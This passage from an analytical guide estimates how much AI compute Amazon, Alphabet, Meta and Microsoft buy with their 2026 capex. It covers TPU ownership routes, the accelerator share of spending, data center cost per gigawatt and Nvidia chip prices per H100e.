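2. The customer takes control of the hardware, and Alphabet generally records the sale as revenue.
3. Alphabet moves the hardware's cost from inventory to cost of revenues.

Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The increase equals about 8% of Alphabet's capex over the same nine months. Some of it may be Pixel phones and other devices, but the finance chief linked the recent build-up to TPU sales. Alphabet began recording revenue from these sales in the second quarter and expects to record a large majority of it in 2027, so this gap between capex and chip production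 will probably widen.

Broadcom, Google's design partner for TPUs, said that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips from it in late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own these chips, which would make it a large-scale owner of compute for the first time. The ownership is not fully settled, because the deal appears to involve a data center that Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic, under what Epoch AI calls a complicated structure.

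Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the year's TPU production. At 2.3 H100e each, those chips equal about 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

A TPU can therefore reach Anthropic in three ways, with a different effect on the accounts each time:

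| Route | Where the cost appears | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rents it from Google Cloud | Alphabet's capex | Alphabet |
| Another provider buys a TPU system from Alphabet and rents it to Anthropic | Alphabet's inventory, then the provider's capex | The provider |
| Anthropic orders it from Broadcom | The buyer's accounts, outside Alphabet's capex | Anthropic, if Epoch AI's expectation is right |

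An estimate of Alphabet's compute from its capex correctly leaves out the last two routes. An estimate from total TPU production includes them, so the forecaster has to subtract the chips that went to other owners.

### A rule for each case

| Case | Compute owned | Compute used | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented from a neocloud | Count them under the neocloud | Move them to the tenant | Count the neocloud's purchase and ignore the rent |
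| Leased building with the tenant's servers | Count the chips under the tenant | Count them under the tenant, or under its customer if it rents them out | Convert the tenant's equipment spending, or both companies' spending at the full cost |
| Joint venture | Count the chips under their buyer; if the venture buys them, use one method of division throughout | Count them under the company that runs work on them | Count each chip once, whatever the stakes |
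| Purchase commitment or lease not yet begun | Zero until delivery | Zero until delivery | Zero until delivery |
| TPU systems for sale | Count them under the customer | Count them under the customer or its tenants | Add them unless the customer's capex is already in the sum |

The worked example estimates how much compute Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will add to what they own, counting finance leases as purchases where the companies' guidance does. Under these rules, nothing needs to be added to its $730 billion for neocloud rent, commitments or the Meta ventures. The result will include chips that the four companies rent out to OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A world total would also include the capex of Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX and other chip buyers, minus their spending on any chips that Microsoft's finance leases already cover.

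## Estimate the share of spending that buys AI chips

An estimated 32% of the four companies' 2026 capex, or $232 billion of the $730 billion, buys accelerators, with a plausible range of 26–37%. No company publishes this share, so a forecaster has to estimate it by narrowing total capex in three steps, one for each share in the main formula.

The formula's first share covers only AI data centers, but companies do not report spending on these separately from spending on ordinary ones. The first cut below therefore includes both kinds, and the third cut removes ordinary servers. The product of the three shares is still the fraction of capex that buys accelerators.

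### Remove what is not for data centers

This cut matters most for Amazon, which also spends on warehouses, delivery and newer businesses such as the satellite network Leo and the robotaxi company Zoox, both named in its third-quarter release (Amazon, 2026). Amazon's filings show how much property and equipment each part of the company added, including AWS, its cloud business. The annual figures below come from Amazon's *SEGMENT INFORMATION*, and those for the latest quarter come from its first-quarter filing (Amazon, 2026).

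| Period | AWS additions, $ billion | Amazon total, $ billion | AWS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 24.8 | 48.3 | 51% |
| 2024 | 53.3 | 85.8 | 62% |
| 2025 | 96.5 | 142.4 | 68% |
| January–March 2026 | 41.5 | 54.8 | 76% |

The 2025 total is about $14 billion higher than the $128 billion of capex in the previous sections, partly because it includes finance leases and equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for. A forecaster should take only the share from this table and apply it to the guidance.

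A single quarter is a poor guide to the year. AWS's share was also 75% in the first quarter of 2025, but it was 68% for the full year. OpenCapital's *Property, plant, and equipment additions*, which compiles the quarterly figures, shows AWS's share of the three business segments' additions falling to 54% in the second quarter of 2025 and rising to 74% in the third. The share varies partly because Amazon divides its servers among the segments by use, which changes with the shopping season. Servers that run Amazon's online store count toward the retail segments, so the AWS share slightly understates spending on data centers.

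Fitzgerald's figures for AWS's capex in the third quarter of 2026 conflict. Fitzgerald reports $51.1 billion, which is 65% of Amazon's $78.7 billion total, but also gives AWS's share as over 73%. The dollar figure is probably the mistake. Fitzgerald reports growth of 102% from a year earlier, when AWS added $28.3 billion according to OpenCapital. That growth would bring AWS to about $57 billion, or 73% of the total.

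The worked example uses 73% for the whole of 2026, with a range of 65–76%. The annual share rose by 11 points in 2024 and 6 points in 2025, and the central figure assumes it rises by another 5 points in 2026. Amazon's statement that the majority of its $220 billion is for AWS is consistent with 73%, but it would be consistent with any figure above half.

The other three companies have no warehouse spending to subtract. Alphabet's finance chief said that the "vast majority" of third-quarter capex went to technical infrastructure, Alphabet's term for its data centers and the equipment in them. The worked example uses 95% for this share, with a range of 90–98%, and assumes the same for Meta. Microsoft needs no such adjustment, because the split it publishes already covers its total capex.

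### Separate IT equipment from buildings and power

Alphabet gives the clearest breakdown of its spending. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centers, whose parts have useful lives of seven to 40 years. An executive said in a talk published by Alphabet that the company builds most of its data centers but also leases some, so its split is a reasonable guide for a company that pays for most of its own buildings.

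The 65% figure is not comparable with the one for a year earlier. Converge Digest reports that Alphabet then spent about 60% of capex on servers and 40% on data centers and networking, but networking is now counted with servers. If networking accounts for 3–13% of data center spending, the range suggested by the cost estimates below, servers alone are now 52–62% of the total, so their share may not have risen.

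Microsoft divides its capex into short-lived assets, mainly servers and the chips inside them, and long-lived assets, mainly buildings. In the quarter to September 2026, about three quarters of its $45.2 billion of capex went to short-lived assets, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). 陆涵之's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026) reports that these were mainly GPUs and general-purpose processors (CPUs), and that the amount included higher memory and storage costs. A year earlier, the short-lived share was roughly half, according to Directions on Microsoft.

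In dollars, short-lived spending rose from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while long-lived spending fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. At least three things besides a shift toward chips helped to raise the short-lived share:

- Microsoft's longer building lives moved some leases out of capex from July 2026.
- Late deliveries from outside suppliers probably pushed some finance leases into later quarters.
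- Higher memory prices made the same servers cost more.

The first effect is large enough to adjust for. The change in buildings' useful lives cut the capex forecast for the second half of 2026 by $15 billion. If half of that cut fell in the September quarter, capex under the old definition would have been $52.7 billion, and the short-lived share would have been 64% instead of 75%.

The worked example's $170 billion for Microsoft mixes the two definitions because the change came halfway through the year. Applying 64% to the $72.9 billion spent in the first half and 75% to the $97.1 billion expected in the second gives $119.5 billion of short-lived assets, or 70% of the year's capex. This assumes the underlying mix was the same in both halves.

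Amazon and Meta publish no comparable split, so the worked example uses Alphabet's 65% for both. It widens the range, taking the low end from engineering estimates and the high end from Microsoft's latest quarter.

### Compare the cost of a gigawatt

Engineering estimates add up the cost of the parts in a data center's design. They usually express the result per gigawatt of power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. IT hardware is therefore 68% of the cost, close to Alphabet's 65%.

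The phrase "server power" matters because a data center's power can be measured in several ways, each including more equipment than the one before. Epoch AI estimates the ratios between these measures for a site running Nvidia's GB200 systems at full load. Servers need 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside them. All IT equipment needs 1.14 times as much as the servers, because it also includes the switches that connect them. The whole facility needs 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment, mainly because of cooling and electrical losses.

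Converting the $44 billion with these ratios gives the following costs for the same data center:

| Cost per gigawatt of | All capital costs, $ billion | IT hardware alone, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| GPU power | 67 | 46 |
| Server power | 44 | 30 |
| IT power | 39 | 26 |
| Facility power | 28 | 19 |

Epoch AI's own figure for facility power is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt, because its data center database uses a typical ratio of 1.3 between facility and IT power instead of 1.4. Announcements of new sites often give gigawatts without specifying whether they refer to facility or IT power. Multiplying a site's facility power by $44 billion per gigawatt would overstate its cost by about half or more.

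The brokerage Bernstein estimates a lower cost, about $35 billion per gigawatt, as summarized in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). That is $5.9 million for each rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, of which $3.4 million is IT hardware and $2.5 million is physical infrastructure. IT hardware is thus 58% of the total, 10 percentage points less than in Epoch AI's estimate.

Bernstein estimates about $20 billion per gigawatt for IT hardware and $15 billion for the rest. Its summary does not specify whether the gigawatt is facility power or server power, so it is unclear why the estimate differs from Epoch AI's. If it is facility power, the hardware cost almost exactly matches Epoch AI's, using the 1.3 ratio, but Bernstein expects buildings to cost $15 billion instead of about $9 billion. If it is server power, the two agree on building costs, but Bernstein expects hardware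 to cost a third less. The percentage shares are safer to compare than the dollar totals because they are the same for either power figure.

Other published figures for spending per gigawatt can differ because they describe different things. Nvidia has quoted $50–60 billion, which Bernstein thinks reflects future, more expensive generations of GPUs. AMD and Broadcom have quoted $15–20 billion, but that is what they could hope to sell into each gigawatt, not the cost of the whole site. Bernstein's own figures for GPUs and networking add up to about $18 billion.

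Epoch AI has since published a second cost model, which estimates that a site with 1 gigawatt of IT power filled with GB200 systems costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. The model spreads each capital cost over the life of the asset and includes a return for investors. The resulting annual charge is 24% of the cost of servers and networking, which wear out quickly, and 13% of the cost of the facility.

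Applying those rates to the older estimate shows how the two models relate:

- IT hardware: $30 billion × 0.24 = $7.2 billion a year.
- Everything else: $14 billion × 0.13 = $1.8 billion a year.
- Total per gigawatt of server power: $9.0 billion a year.
- Total per gigawatt of IT power: $9.0 billion ÷ 1.14 = $7.9 billion a year.

Electricity adds about $0.6 billion under the newer model's assumptions, which brings the total to the same $8.5 billion. The newer model also includes maintenance, staff and taxes, so its capital costs are probably slightly lower than the older ones.

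The share of capex has to come from a breakdown of upfront costs, not annual ones. In the older estimate, IT hardware is 68% of upfront cost but 80% of annual capital cost, because servers need replacing sooner than the rest of the data center. Annual costs also depend heavily on assumed lifetimes. Epoch AI's annual figure of $8.5 billion would rise to about $13 billion if IT equipment lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven, even though the upfront spending would be the same.

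### Remove the equipment that is not an accelerator

Bernstein's estimate also breaks the cost down by component. The dollar column applies its percentages to $35 billion.

| Component | Share of total cost | $ billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | 13.7 |
| Networking | 13% | 4.6 |
| CPUs | 3% | 1.1 |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | 0.4–0.5 |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | about a third | about 11.5 |
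| Everything else | about 10% | about 4 |

The networking figure covers switches, cables and the network chips inside servers. Switches alone are about 3% of the total, and Alphabet may count some of the other parts as servers, which is why the range for networking in its accounts was so wide.

In an AI data center that uses Nvidia's systems, GPUs are 39% of the total cost and IT hardware as a whole is 58%, so GPUs make up about two thirds of the IT hardware cost. If GPUs were the same share of IT hardware in Epoch AI's estimate, they would be 46% of the total cost. Together, the two estimates suggest that GPUs account for 39–46% of the cost of a new Nvidia-based site.

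In-house chips make up a smaller share of spending because they cost less. Bernstein assumes that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, is about 70%, compared with about 50% for the companies that help design in-house chips. Suppose a data center costs $100, with $39 going to GPUs, $19 to other IT hardware and $42 to everything else. At a 70% margin, the GPUs cost 30% of $39, or $11.70, to make. If the seller's margin were 50%, the buyer would pay $23.40 for them. The chips would then be 55% of the $42.40 spent on IT hardware, instead of two thirds, and 28% of the $84.40 total, instead of 39%.

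In this example the buyer gets the same number of equally good chips for less money, so the lower share does not mean less compute. A forecaster who uses the lower share also needs to use a lower chip price. Combining the Nvidia share with an in-house price would overstate the number of chips, and the opposite combination would understate it.

Both percentages describe data centers built only for AI. Hyperscalers also buy ordinary servers to run websites, databases and office software, and they replace old equipment. AI may increase this spending. Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers who spend more on AI also use more of AWS's core services, such as ordinary computing and storage.

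None of the four companies reports how much of its IT equipment is for AI. The worked example assumes 85%, with a range of 75–95%, and this is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Most of the recent increase in spending has been for AI, which supports a high figure. Rising memory prices support a lower one, because ordinary servers and storage also need memory.

For companies that mainly buy Nvidia chips, the third cut is 0.85 × 0.67 = 57%. For a company using only in-house chips, it would be 0.85 × 0.55 = 47%. The worked example uses 57% (range 50–64%) for Meta and Microsoft, and 50% (range 41–58%) for Alphabet and Amazon because they use both kinds.

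### Why the share changes from year to year

A company has to pay for most of a building before it can install chips there. The sites that Epoch AI tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of facility power. When a company expands quickly, it pays for this year's chips and for the larger buildings that will hold next year's, so chips make up a smaller share of its capex than they would at a steady pace.

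Suppose a company has been installing 1 gigawatt of servers every year at Epoch AI's costs, and it pays for each building the year before it installs the servers. Each year, its capex is $30 billion for equipment plus $14 billion for buildings. Accelerators are two thirds of the equipment cost, or $20 billion, which is 45% of capex. The company then decides to install 2 gigawatts a year, starting in year 2.

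| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers installed, gigawatts | 1 | 2 |
| IT equipment, $ billion | 30 | 60 |
| Buildings for the following year, $ billion | 28 | 28 |
| Capex, $ billion | 58 | 88 |
| Accelerators, $ billion | 20 | 40 |
| **Accelerator share if the company builds** | **34%** | **45%** |
| **Accelerator share if it leases its buildings** | **67%** | **67%** |

In year 1, capex rises by 32%, but the company buys no more chips than before. A forecaster using the old 45% share would expect $26 billion of accelerators instead of $20 billion. In year 2, capex rises by 52% and chip purchases double to $40 billion. Applying year 1's 34% share would give $30 billion, a quarter too low.

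The last row assumes leases that do not count as capex, which is close to Oracle's case. If a company gradually moves from building data centers to leasing them, chips will make up a growing share of its reported capex even if nothing changes inside the data centers.

The example follows a simple rule:

**IT equipment share = 30 ÷ (30 + 14 × g)**

Here g is the capacity the company will install next year divided by the capacity it installs this year. At a steady pace, g is 1 and the share is 68%. If capacity additions double every year, g is 2 and the share stays at 52%. If additions halve, the share rises to 81% because the company is still buying chips to fill buildings it paid for earlier.

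Alphabet's 65% looks high under this rule. That share corresponds to additions growing by only about 15% a year, but Alphabet's capex in the third quarter was 114% higher than a year earlier. Higher equipment prices, leased buildings that aren't counted in capex, and a shorter delay between building and installation could each explain part of the gap.

Hood told analysts that in the past few years Microsoft had been "short the space or the power" for its GPUs and CPUs, rather than short of the chips themselves, as CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reported. A company short of space or power spends heavily on sites first and on chips once the sites are ready. The rise in short-lived assets from half of Microsoft's spending to three quarters fits this pattern, although the accounting change explains a good part of it.

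A one-year forecast can therefore use the latest disclosed split, but a forecast for several years should let the chips' share of spending change. That share will tend to fall when companies start a new round of construction and rise again as they fill the buildings with chips.

### The share for each company

Multiplying the three cuts gives the central estimates. For Amazon, 0.73 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 24%.

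| Company | Data centers | IT equipment | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 73% (65–76%) | 65% (58–75%) | 50% (41–58%) |
| Alphabet | 95% (90–98%) | 65% (60–70%) | 50% (41–58%) |
| Meta | 95% (90–98%) | 65% (58–75%) | 57% (50–64%) |
| Microsoft | Included in the next column | 70% (64–75%) | 57% (50–64%) |

If the errors in the three cuts are independent, the usual way to combine them is to square the percentage errors, add them and take the square root. Multiplying all the low values together would make the range too wide, because the three cuts are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by the full amount. Amazon's low values are 11%, 11% and 18% below its central ones, so the combined error is √(11² + 11² + 18²) ≈ 24%, which lowers Amazon's share from 24% to 18%.

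| Company | Low | Central | High | Central, $ billion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18% | 24% | 29% | 53 | AWS share from filings; no split by asset type |
| Alphabet | 25% | 31% | 36% | 62 | Its own split for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | 29% | 35% | 42% | 49 | Alphabet's split and engineering estimates |
| Microsoft | 34% | 40% | 46% | 68 | Its own split, adjusted for leases |
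| Total | 26% | 32% | 37% | 232 | |

Amazon's share is low mainly because of its warehouses, and Microsoft's is high partly because it leases buildings that no longer count as capex, so the shares don't rank the companies by their commitment to AI. Meta's estimate has the least evidence behind it because its first two cuts come from other companies or from engineering models.

Amazon's 24% share may still be too high. D'Innocenzio reported that Jassy said in October the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 570,000 a quarter. Amazon's third-quarter capex was $78.7 billion, so a 24% share is $19 billion, or about $33,000 per chip. Bernstein's figures imply about $32,000 for one of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, but many of Amazon's accelerators are its own cheaper Trainium chips, so the average should be lower. Chips that Amazon had bought but not yet installed could explain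 the difference, so the worked example still uses 24%.

The low and high totals are the sums of the companies' low and high values, which assumes that their errors move together. This is mostly right for the third cut, because all four estimates use the same assumption about ordinary servers. If AI equipment were 75% of IT equipment instead of 85%, estimated accelerator spending would be 12% lower at every company, or about $27 billion lower in total.

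The later steps of the worked example use **$232 billion of accelerator spending in 2026, with a range of $188–273 billion**. The range reflects only uncertainty about the share, with capex fixed at $730 billion.

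## Set the price of Nvidia compute

The worked example uses a 2026 price of $15,000 per H100e for Nvidia's accelerators, with a plausible range of $12,000–19,000. Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips. Published "GPU prices" for the same Blackwell chip range from about $32,000 to $81,000, depending on how much of the surrounding equipment they include.

### Chip, server, rack and installed cluster

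Nvidia's main Blackwell GPUs are the B200 and the B300, an upgrade with more memory. Most of them ship inside systems called GB200 and GB300, which have one Nvidia CPU for every two GPUs. The most common configuration is the NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs.

| Price level | What the price covers | Example | $ per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chip | The GPU and its built-in memory | H100, 2023 | 24,000 |
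| Bare chip | The same | B200 | about 32,000 |
| Server | Eight GPUs plus CPUs, ordinary memory and network parts | H100, 2023 | 34,000 |
| Full rack | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the network inside the rack | GB200 NVL72 | 36,000–49,000 |
| Installed cluster | Racks, the network between them, building, cooling and power supply | GB200 | about 81,000 |

Both H100 prices come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as quoted by Epoch AI. The rack prices range from the bank HSBC's $2.6 million to SemiAnalysis's $3.5 million. The $32,000 price for a bare B200 follows from Bernstein's cost breakdown in the previous section and falls within the $30,000–40,000 range that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, quoted in March 2024.

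The installed price follows from Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power:

- A B200 in a GB200 system is rated at 1,200 watts, and servers need 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, or about 1,840 watts per GPU.
- One gigawatt of server power therefore runs about 545,000 GPUs.
- $44 billion ÷ 545,000 = about $81,000 per GPU.

Bernstein's $5.9 million per rack gives almost the same answer, $82,000.

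The rack price is the easiest to misuse because it lies between the two prices in the main formula. A company that spends $10 billion on a complete GB200 data center at $81,000 per GPU gets about 123,000 GPUs. Dividing the $10 billion by a rack price of $46,000 gives 217,000, which is 76% too many. Dividing an accelerator budget by the rack price gives too few. A $4 billion budget buys 125,000 bare chips at $32,000 each, but the rack price gives only 87,000.

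News reports often don't make clear what a price covers. In 2024 Google reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on the same number for Stargate Abilene, or $100,000 each. Epoch AI considers the $40 billion figure inconsistent with rack prices, which would give a total of about $20 billion. It may include other equipment or a later expansion of the site. A forecaster who took $100,000 as the chip price would count less than a third of the chips the money could buy.

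### Prices per H100e

Comparing prices across chip generations requires each chip's rating in H100e. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 8-bit precision for the H200, the same as the H100, and 5,000 for each GPU in a GB200 or GB300 system. A Blackwell GPU in one of these systems therefore counts as 5,000 ÷ 1,979 = 2.53 H100e. One sold separately runs about 10% slower and counts as 2.27 H100e.

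Nvidia began shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. It did not disclose the number shipped or an average price, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026), so the table has no price per H100e for Rubin.

| GPU | Estimated price, $ | Date | H100e per GPU | Price per H100e, $ | Price source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
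| H100 and H200 | 22,000–30,000 | 2025 | 1.00 | 22,000–30,000 | Epoch AI |
| B200, in GB200 systems | 33,000–42,000 | 2025 | 2.53 | 13,100–16,600 | Epoch AI |
| B300, in GB300 systems | 38,000–49,000 | 2025 | 2.53 | 15,000–19,400 | Epoch AI |
| Rubin | Not disclosed | November 2026 | – | – | Blackwood |

These prices are Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's revenue per GPU. They are somewhat higher than bare-chip prices because Nvidia sells some GPUs as part of complete servers. They leave out most networking, which Nvidia reports separately.

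Epoch AI takes the geometric mean of each price range, which is the square root of the low price times the high price. This gives about $25,600 per H100e for the H100 and H200, $14,700 for the B200 and $17,100 for the B300. The price of 8-bit compute therefore fell 42% from the H100 and H200 to the B200. It then rose 16% with the B300 because buyers paid for extra memory that doesn't increase 8-bit speed.

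In 4-bit work, the B300 is 1.5 times as fast as the B200, so each operation costs about 23% less. IFP finds that the H200 and B300 offer similar memory speed per dollar. Memory speed usually limits how fast a chip can run a model, so a buyer who mainly runs models gains less from Blackwell than the price per H100e suggests.

IFP estimates that an H200 delivers about 70% as much 8-bit compute per dollar as a B300. Epoch AI's prices imply a similar figure, 67%.

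### How Epoch AI infers average prices

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI gets from one to the other in four steps:

1. It takes Nvidia's data center revenue and keeps the part labeled "compute", which has made up 80–85% of the total in recent years. Most of the rest is networking.
2. It subtracts the 1–5% of compute revenue that it attributes to software and cloud services.
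3. It divides the remainder among GPU models, mainly using Nvidia's comments to investors. For example, the B300 accounted for two thirds of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to October 2025.
4. It divides each model's revenue by a price range based on media and analyst reports.

Suppose Nvidia earns $30 billion from Blackwell in a quarter, two thirds of it from the B300. At the central prices, $20 billion buys about 464,000 B300s and $10 billion buys about 269,000 B200s. That is about 732,000 GPUs at an average price of $41,000. The average depends on the product mix, so it can rise even if neither chip gets more expensive.

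When Nvidia does disclose how many chips it sold, dividing revenue by that number gives an average price. In late 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, excluding China, which works out to $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue assigns about $126 billion to these chips, which suggests sales of about 4.2 million at an average price closer to $30,000. Huang's figures may be rounded, and the $126 billion probably includes some server parts and cheaper GPUs. Epoch AI therefore set its Hopper prices somewhat above the reported prices of bare chips.

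Huang also said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip. Each Blackwell GPU has two, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million for the same period, about 15% fewer.

Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may be too high, which could explain the gap. To explain all of it, the B200's central price would have to fall from $37,200 to $31,500 and the B300's from $43,100 to $36,500. But Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper, slower Blackwell versions than the model includes, or Epoch AI may have attributed too much revenue to Hopper.

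### The hyperscaler discount

Hyperscalers may pay less than the average customer because they buy so much. SemiAnalysis reports that they pay 5–10% less for Hopper and Blackwell servers than neoclouds do. Epoch AI uses this discount to adjust its estimates of how many chips each hyperscaler gets for its money.

The discount is relative to what other customers pay, but the average price already includes the hyperscalers' discounted purchases. Let P be the price for other customers, d the discount and h the hyperscalers' share of the market.

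- Hyperscalers pay P × (1 − d).
- The average price is h × P × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × P, which simplifies to P × (1 − hd).
- Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price shows how many more chips they get per dollar than the average price implies:

**adjustment = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)**

Epoch AI sets h at about 50%. A 5% discount then gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.03, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06. Hyperscalers therefore get 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average price implies. Using 1 ÷ (1 − d) would give 5–11%, which is too high because it treats the average price as the price other customers pay.

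The adjustment shrinks as hyperscalers' share of the market grows. Hyperscalers accounted for $60 billion (56%) of Nvidia's $108 billion in data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to 刘蕊's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Nvidia's earnings call. That share lowers the adjustment to 1.02–1.05.

The discount may also be smaller than SemiAnalysis's figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia supports neoclouds, including by investing in them, to avoid depending on a few powerful buyers. On the November call, Nvidia said that it charges all customers the same prices and allocates chips based on whether buyers have sites and funding ready. If this is true of GPU prices, hyperscalers' savings on servers may come from the companies that assemble the servers.

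The adjustment applies only to a market-average price. A quote for what hyperscalers pay already includes any discount, so adjusting it would count the discount twice.

### What gross margin says about prices

Gross margin links a chip's price to the cost of making it. If g is the margin, the cost is the remaining share of the price, 1 − g. Rearranging gives:

**price = unit cost ÷ (1 − g)**

Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. At a 75% margin the price would be $6,400 ÷ 0.25 = $25,600, and at 80% it would be $32,000. Because small differences in a high margin change the price so much, Epoch AI trusts this method less than one based on Nvidia's revenue, especially as Nvidia does not disclose the B200's own margin.

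By this formula, each extra dollar of component cost adds four dollars to the price at a 75% margin. Epoch AI estimates that the B300's additional memory costs about $1,500, which would raise the price by about $6,000 if Nvidia earned the same margin on it.

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, compared with 75.0% in the previous quarter and 73.4% a year earlier. It expects 71–72% in the next quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). 刘蕊 reports that Nvidia called this the low point and expects a recovery to 72–73% in fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027.

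Nvidia gives no reason for the drop in its written outlook. In August, after the company had said it expected margins to narrow, Financial News (2026), drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, attributed the decline to higher memory chip costs. Another possible factor, according to Blackwood, is that Nvidia sells more complete racks, which contain parts with different cost structures.

Several different price changes could produce the same fall in margin, so a forecaster can't infer a price cut from the margin alone. The table starts with a hypothetical $40,000 GPU at a 74.8% margin and shows three ways the margin could fall to 71.5%, the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast.

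| Case | Unit cost, $ | Price, $ | GPUs per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,080 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| Nvidia cuts the price and costs stay the same | 10,080 | 35,400 | 28,300 |
| Costs rise by 13% and the price stays the same | 11,400 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| Costs rise by 25% and Nvidia passes on part of the increase | 12,600 | 44,200 | 22,600 |

The same fall in margin could mean 13% more chips per dollar or 10% fewer. Nvidia's reported margin also covers everything it sells, including networking equipment and gaming chips, so a shift in product mix can change the margin even if GPU prices stay the same. According to 刘蕊, product mix helped push the October quarter's margin above Nvidia's forecast.

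Evidence from late 2026 suggests that components are getting more expensive, and there is little sign of cheaper chips. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. Nvidia also told investors that the cost of renting a B300 had risen by more than 60% since the chip's launch. Rental prices depend on demand for compute as well as hardware costs, so this increase does not show that purchase prices rose equally fast. But Nvidia has little reason to cut prices when its customers can charge that much more to rent out its chips.

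### How chip prices affect compute per dollar of capex

If chips become cheaper, a company can afford more of them, but it also has to pay for more servers, networking and buildings. Let s be the chips' share of the full cost, and let x be the fraction by which their price falls. If the original full cost is 1, the new cost has two parts:

- The chips cost s × (1 − x).
- Everything else still costs 1 − s.

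The total is 1 − sx. The same capex therefore buys more compute by a factor of:

**change in compute per dollar = 1 ÷ (1 − sx)**

At $32,000 for a bare B200 and $81,000 for an installed one, the chip's share of the installed price, s, is about 0.4. If the chip price halves, compute per dollar rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 1.25, or 25%. Dividing spending by the chip price alone would give a 100% increase.

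| Change in chip price | Change in compute per dollar, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| Falls by 50% | +25% |
| Falls by 20% | +9% |
| Rises by 20% | −7% |
| Rises by 50% | −17% |

Even free chips would raise compute per dollar by only 67%, because the other 60% of the cost would remain.

The long form of the main formula gives the same result if the forecaster also updates the accelerator share. After the price halves, chips cost 0.2 out of a total of 0.8, so their share falls from 40% to 25%. Halving the price would double the number of chips at a constant share, but the smaller share multiplies that by 25 ÷ 40 = 0.625, so the number of chips grows by a factor of 2 × 0.625 = 1.25.

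The formula assumes that the other costs per chip stay fixed and that the chip's speed and power use do not change. These assumptions suit a price change for an existing chip, but a new generation usually breaks them. A more general version is:

**full cost per H100e = (chip price + other costs per chip) ÷ H100e per chip**

The B200's full cost per H100e is ($32,000 + $49,000) ÷ 2.53, or about $32,000. A successor chip that cost twice as much, ran twice as fast and needed 20% more spending on everything else would have the same chip price per H100e. But its full cost per H100e would be ($64,000 + $58,800) ÷ 5.06, or about $24,300, so a dollar of capex would buy 32% more compute. The gain comes from spreading the cost of the building and servers over more operations.

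IT power per H100e similarly fell between Hopper and Blackwell, from 1,472 watts to about 820, so each unit of compute needs much less cooling and power equipment. Epoch AI estimates IT power at 1,472 watts for an H100 or H200 and 2,080 watts for a B200.

### The Nvidia price for the worked example

The previous section's accelerator budget of $232 billion excludes the rest of the server, so it should be divided by the price of a bare chip, which is lower than Epoch AI's figure for revenue per GPU.

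By late 2025 the B300 was already Nvidia's best-selling GPU, so it is the natural basis for 2026. Two routes give nearly the same price:

- Epoch AI puts the B300 10–20% above the B200. Adding 15% to the $32,000 bare-chip price gives $36,800, or $14,600 per H100e.
- Lowering Epoch AI's B300 price to match Huang's count of Blackwell GPUs gives $36,500, or $14,500 per H100e.

Both routes rely on price reports from 2024 and 2025. Since then, higher memory costs have probably raised the price per H100e, while Rubin has probably lowered it. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter. If that doubles in the next quarter, Rubin will account for about 14% of Nvidia's revenue from February 2026 to January 2027, based on Nvidia's reported revenue and latest forecast. If Rubin also cuts the price per H100e by 42%, as the B200 did, it will lower the year's average price by about 9%.

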